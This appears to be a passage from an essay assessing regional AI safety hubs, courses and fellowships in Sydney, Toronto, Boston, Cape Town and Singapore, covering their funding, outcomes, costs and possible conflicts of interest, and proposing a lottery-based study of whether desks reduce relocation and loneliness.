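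Reports of crowding in Berkeley suggest that the second assumption is more accurate for most people. The first may still fit someone whose work depends on one of a few specialists, because each additional colleague raises the chance that the right one is there. The calculation also changes if the office mostly serves people like the Denver engineer, because the Bay Area loses nobody if none of the 20 would have moved there.

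### Sydney and Toronto: somewhere to stay

Sydney's office opened in March 2025 with a little over $5,000 from small donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $38,000 that June, and Brayden McLean of Anthropic gave $10,000 a year later. Membership grew from 10 in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026. Kyriacos had set a target in *Year 2 Funding Proposal* of at least 30 different members in the first year. Growth seems to have been slower than he hoped, although the count of 17 may leave out members who had left.

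The Sydney office's best result is Lyptus Research. Three researchers and a future board member were working separately in the office before they founded it together. Lyptus then took METR's well-known measurement of the length of tasks that AI can complete and adapted it to cyberattacks. The Sydney organisers claim only "some credit", which is reasonable, since people working on similar problems in one city might have met anyway. Still, this is the clearest case of a regional office contributing to local jobs that might not otherwise exist.

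The office also houses people who already had jobs, including staff of FAR.AI. AIS ANZ's *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)* asked for money to open the space, partly because a physical hub would give the government something to invest in. The Australian government set up its own AI safety institute, and some of the institute's staff now use the hub's desks.

Trajectory Labs has run Toronto's hub since 1 January 2025 with funding from Open Philanthropy. At the time of its public announcement, more than 30 people had 24-hour access to its downtown office. The full-time AI safety workers among them were mostly independent or worked remotely for nonprofits. One was a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and another had a research residency at FAR.AI. The rest included students and people changing careers.

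The benefit to remote workers is fairly clear even without outcome figures. They already had jobs in the field while living in Toronto, and the office gave them colleagues to eat lunch with twice a week. Whether the office relieves the pressure to move depends mainly on what happens to the career changers. It does if they find remote jobs and keep their desks, but if their only offers come from Berkeley, it has mainly made it easier for them to move there. Trajectory Labs hasn't published figures showing which is more common.

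A third way to stay is to bring in work from abroad, as a team in Cape Town has done. At AI Safety Cape Town's *Community Update*, a 15-person event, two members described their team's work for the British government's institute, building tests of what AI systems can do by themselves. They didn't need a British visa or an employer in South Africa to do this work.

### Boston, Cape Town and Singapore: people passing through

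Boston's hub has led to some departures. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), founded in 2022, supports AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT and shares its Harvard Square office with them. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists four grants totalling about $2.2 million, more than half of it in a single grant for running costs, including those of the student groups. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2025) lists a further $350,000 for a summer fellowship with up to 15 places.

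According to CBAI, some members of the first fellowship joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Constellation, both in the Bay Area, while others set up their own research group. About half received extensions of up to four months, so some continued their research without having found a permanent job. CBAI doesn't say how many took each route. Its examples also come from a recruitment notice, which would tend to feature the best-known employers, and those are mostly in the Bay Area.

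These departures aren't necessarily a failure. Many fellows are probably students or recent graduates who expected to move, and a few months in Boston may have helped them get better jobs. But the programme does little to help an engineer who lives in Boston and can't leave.

Atlanta's experience suggests that a city doesn't need a shared office to start students on this path. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their university group placed at least 15 members in AI safety roles that year, though they call the year an outlier. Atlanta is on the advocates' list of cities without a hub, so Boston's results would also need to be compared with those of good student groups.

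The largest programme in Cape Town mostly brought in people from abroad. AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship, ending in April 2026, on cooperation among AI systems and between AI systems and people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that it had 10 fellows from eight countries, with about 100 applicants for each place. The foundation and two other funders paid for it. Since each country had at least one fellow, at most three could have been South African, and at most four could have come from anywhere in Africa.

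Foreign fellows can still help local people. More than 80 guests came to the closing event at the University of Cape Town, and the organisers gained experience and a reputation. The programme at first had money for only six fellows, which Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* called too few to provide the contacts that fellows usually gain from such programmes. But Cape Town's AI safety community doesn't grow much when ten fellows fly home after three months.

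Condor Camp, an earlier camp held in South Africa in November 2024, did more to build a local community. Six of its 24 participants started the first AI safety groups at two universities. About eight applied for entry-level positions; all of them passed the first screening and two got further. Two participants also joined the Cape Town team's work for the British institute.

The camp is one of the few programmes to have surveyed participants before and after. At the start, 15 of them saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field, and that number had fallen by 28% by the end. AI safety career goals became 12% more common. People tend to leave camps feeling enthusiastic and capable, so a follow-up survey a year later would be better evidence of whether either change lasted.

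Singapore's hub has changed the most. The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH) began in early 2025 as a shared office and local community, and 112 people came to its launch party. Since December 2025 it has been turning into an international research organisation. According to its September 2026 job notice, *Head of Operations*, SASH grew from the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff to 10 in less than a year and was planning to double that number. It has tested a leading Chinese AI model for dangerous abilities and done joint research with the governments of Singapore and South Korea.

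This growth creates jobs outside the established hubs, as advocates wanted, but the jobs aren't tied to Singapore. The founder is mainly based in London, SASH is setting up a British charity, and whoever takes the advertised job can live in either country or work remotely. SASH also describes former participants as working in government, AI companies and other safety organisations, without saying how many or where. A Singaporean looking for friends who share their concerns may have gained less from the past year than SASH has, though SASH plans a permanent local office for up to 40 people.

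Another employer, FAR.AI, has come to Singapore. It announced the office, its first abroad, in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore*, more than a year after one of its staff spoke at SASH's launch party. The hub may have helped by showing that people in the field could live and work there. Singapore's Economic Development Board, whose job is to attract employers, carried the announcement, so the government's interest may have mattered at least as much.

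Full-time fellowships in these cities have the same drawback for the Denver engineer as one in Berkeley. SASH's Singapore AI Safety Fellowship paid S$5,000 a month plus housing and travel from September to December 2026, and required fellows to relocate throughout. Boston's spring fellowship lasted ten weeks, provided housing and required an American work permit. A regional hub can therefore repeat the problem it is supposed to solve if it mainly offers programmes for people who are free to travel.

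A hub's own targets can encourage it to send members to other cities. In the Lisbon founder's plan, one criterion for a new hub's success is that at least five people from its city are accepted for further fellowships or AI safety positions. The plan counts a remote job that lets someone stay in Bucharest the same as a move to London. If funders asked for separate counts of people who stayed and people who moved, organisers would have more reason to look for remote employers and to found organisations locally.

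### Friends, favours and who gets in

A shared office should reduce isolation more reliably than it produces jobs, because it offers company from the first day. Loneliness was common among respondents to the 2024 survey of Australia and New Zealand, and Sydney members now have an office to go to on weekdays, monthly meetups, and visits from researchers in town for conferences. Nobody appears to have published data on members' loneliness before and after they joined any of these hubs, so the case for this benefit rests on personal accounts and common sense.

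A small hub can also make members more dependent on a few people than they would be in Berkeley. In Sydney, one of the office's two directors sits on Lyptus's board and the other helps run TARA. A Lyptus researcher helped run a fellowship in the same building. The organisers want to give A$6,000 grants to people starting projects. They see it as an advantage that they can judge applicants from working beside them instead of relying on a written application.

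That would be quick, take little effort, and probably be more accurate than a form. But someone who argued with the organisers over lunch might then worry about losing both a desk and a grant, with no other office in town to go to. The organisers named two people who later worked at Lyptus as examples of who the grants could have helped, which shows how easily friends and applicants overlap in a group of 20. A decision-maker from Toronto or Singapore could review these cases, since the hubs in Sydney, Singapore, Cape Town and Toronto already belong to the same network.

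Members with outside employers have some protection if they fall out with the organisers. The Sydney office is used by university students, government staff, and current and former engineers at Atlassian, a large software company. An Atlassian engineer who quarrelled with the organisers would still have a salary and colleagues who had never heard of the quarrel. The Denver engineer would have the same advantage and, unlike a newcomer to Berkeley, would also have old friends and relatives nearby.

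The hubs differ in what they offer people they turn down. Trajectory Labs gives free membership only to applicants it admits, so a desk in Toronto may carry some prestige. But *Toronto AI Aligners* advertises public events for $5, free for students and job seekers, with a live stream for those who can't come. People without a desk can attend a talk on monitoring AI systems and meet members there. The Lightcone Offices had nothing comparable, since outsiders generally needed a member's invitation.

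Selective fellowships are more likely to recreate the old hierarchy. Cape Town's fellowship accepted about 1% of applicants, compared with 4 to 7% at MATS recently, and SASH's programmes attract up to 6,000 applicants a round. At those rates, a place in a regional programme becomes a credential, and the people who get one could often have joined a programme elsewhere. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship tells applicants who want prestige to look elsewhere. It also offers no stipend, which keeps out some people who need the money.

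In 2022, a Boston organiser predicted that an office in Cambridge would bring some of Berkeley's hierarchy with it. Someone could now test that prediction by asking both the students who use the Harvard Square office and those who don't.

### Courses from home and short visits

TARA, the part-time course for people who can't go away for a fellowship, costs far less than a hub. Its participants work in pairs on Saturdays. The first round, held in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. It cost only A$899 a person because the venues were free and the organisers were either volunteers or paid from other grants.

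Those who finished estimated, on average, that they would have had a 42% chance of completing the same material alone. They made this estimate afterwards, and people who had just finished a course they liked may have underrated their own discipline. But most of them also had jobs or studies, and the Saturdays gave them a fixed time and a partner who would notice if they didn't turn up. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety, while one was less motivated because the material was so hard.

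Kyriacos had aimed for more than half of participants to move into AI safety roles within a year. Broeren reported that nine of 15 tracked graduates (60%) had found AI safety roles or fellowships. If none of the other four graduates had, the rate would be 47%. Three of the early successes were part-time jobs that came from course projects, and part-time work suits people who can't give up a salary all at once. TARA has since expanded, and *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick Takes* announced about 75 places across six Asia-Pacific cities for early 2026.

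The in-person Saturday meetings seem to matter. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship ran first in person, with five fellows, and then online, and its organisers judged the online round much less effective. Three of the first five now work in AI safety, and a fourth helped found an organisation that still exists but now works on other things. Several people from the online round also work in the field. The organisers warn that these jobs don't show what effect the fellowship had, and that the field has become much more competitive since.

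MATS may already have better data on whether hubs help. In 2024 it supported 36 scholars for four months in London, in Berkeley and remotely, and 75% of them published their results in some form. If it compared the three groups and adjusted for how promising each scholar had looked beforehand, it could estimate how much less research people produce when they work remotely. The groups would still differ in other ways, since scholars usually have a reason for choosing where they work.

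Unlike a local course, a short visit gives people time with senior researchers and a chance to find out whether they want to live in a hub. MATS offered ten-week fellowships in autumn 2026 with housing, meals, travel and $5,000 a month, plus $8,000 a month for computing. A parent in Denver probably can't go away for ten weeks, but might manage one or two.

| Option | Approximate cost per person | What the money covers |
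|---|---|---|
| TARA, 2025 | $575 | 14 Saturdays and online teaching, with organisers' pay excluded |
| Sydney office, 2026–27 | Under $2,800 a year | A shared desk |
| Boston summer fellowship, 2025 | At least $23,000 | A full-time summer fellowship |
| MATS fellowship, autumn 2026 | $30,000 | Ten weeks' stipend and computing, with housing, meals and travel extra |

These options provide different things, so the cheapest isn't automatically the best value. TARA prepares people who are new to technical work, while MATS fellows already do research. The cost gap is still large enough to matter. One MATS place costs as much as about 50 TARA places at 2025 costs, or perhaps 10 if organisers were paid properly and costs rose fivefold.

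Visits to a larger hub can make home seem worse, as happened in Vancouver when members came back from Berkeley and lost interest in their own group. Visitors who return to a local office have people there to talk to about the trip and can work with them on what they learned. Visits and local offices may therefore work better together than either does alone, because the office provides regular company and the visit provides contacts that a group of 20 can't.

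### How to find out whether a hub helps

A first test of whether the Sydney office helps would be unusually easy, because Kyriacos asked people in Australia and New Zealand about loneliness, self-doubt and barriers to their careers before it opened. Someone could ask the same questions again in Sydney and in cities that still have no office. If loneliness fell in Sydney and stayed the same in Brisbane, the office would be a plausible cause. But only 36 people across the two countries answered the loneliness question the first time, so such a result could easily be due to chance.

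Hubs turn people away, so in a stronger study the organisers would fill the last few desks by lottery among applicants who were about equally suitable. Researchers would then follow everyone in the draw for two years. Winners and losers should start out similar in ambition, savings and attachment to their city, so later differences between them would mostly come from having a desk.

Participants would answer the same questions before the draw, after six months and after two years:

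- where they live, where their employer is, and whether they want to move
- how often they feel lonely, and how well they sleep
- how many of their five closest friends work in AI safety
- whether they have recently kept quiet about a criticism for fear of losing a job, a grant or a desk

If 40% of people without a desk moved away within two years and a desk reduced that to 25%, the study would need about 300 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. About 130 would be enough to detect a moderate effect on loneliness. No single hub is that large, so the four in the network would have to pool their draws over several years. Fellowships could take part much sooner, because they reject hundreds of people for every cohort, and many of those must be close to the cutoff for acceptance.

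Researchers could offer a funded week in Berkeley or a place on a part-time course to some of the applicants who didn't get a desk, to compare these cheaper options with a desk. They would also have to keep track of people who left the city or gave up on AI safety. Otherwise they couldn't distinguish a member who moved to San Francisco for a job they loved from one who went back to ordinary software work because nobody in AI safety would hire them.
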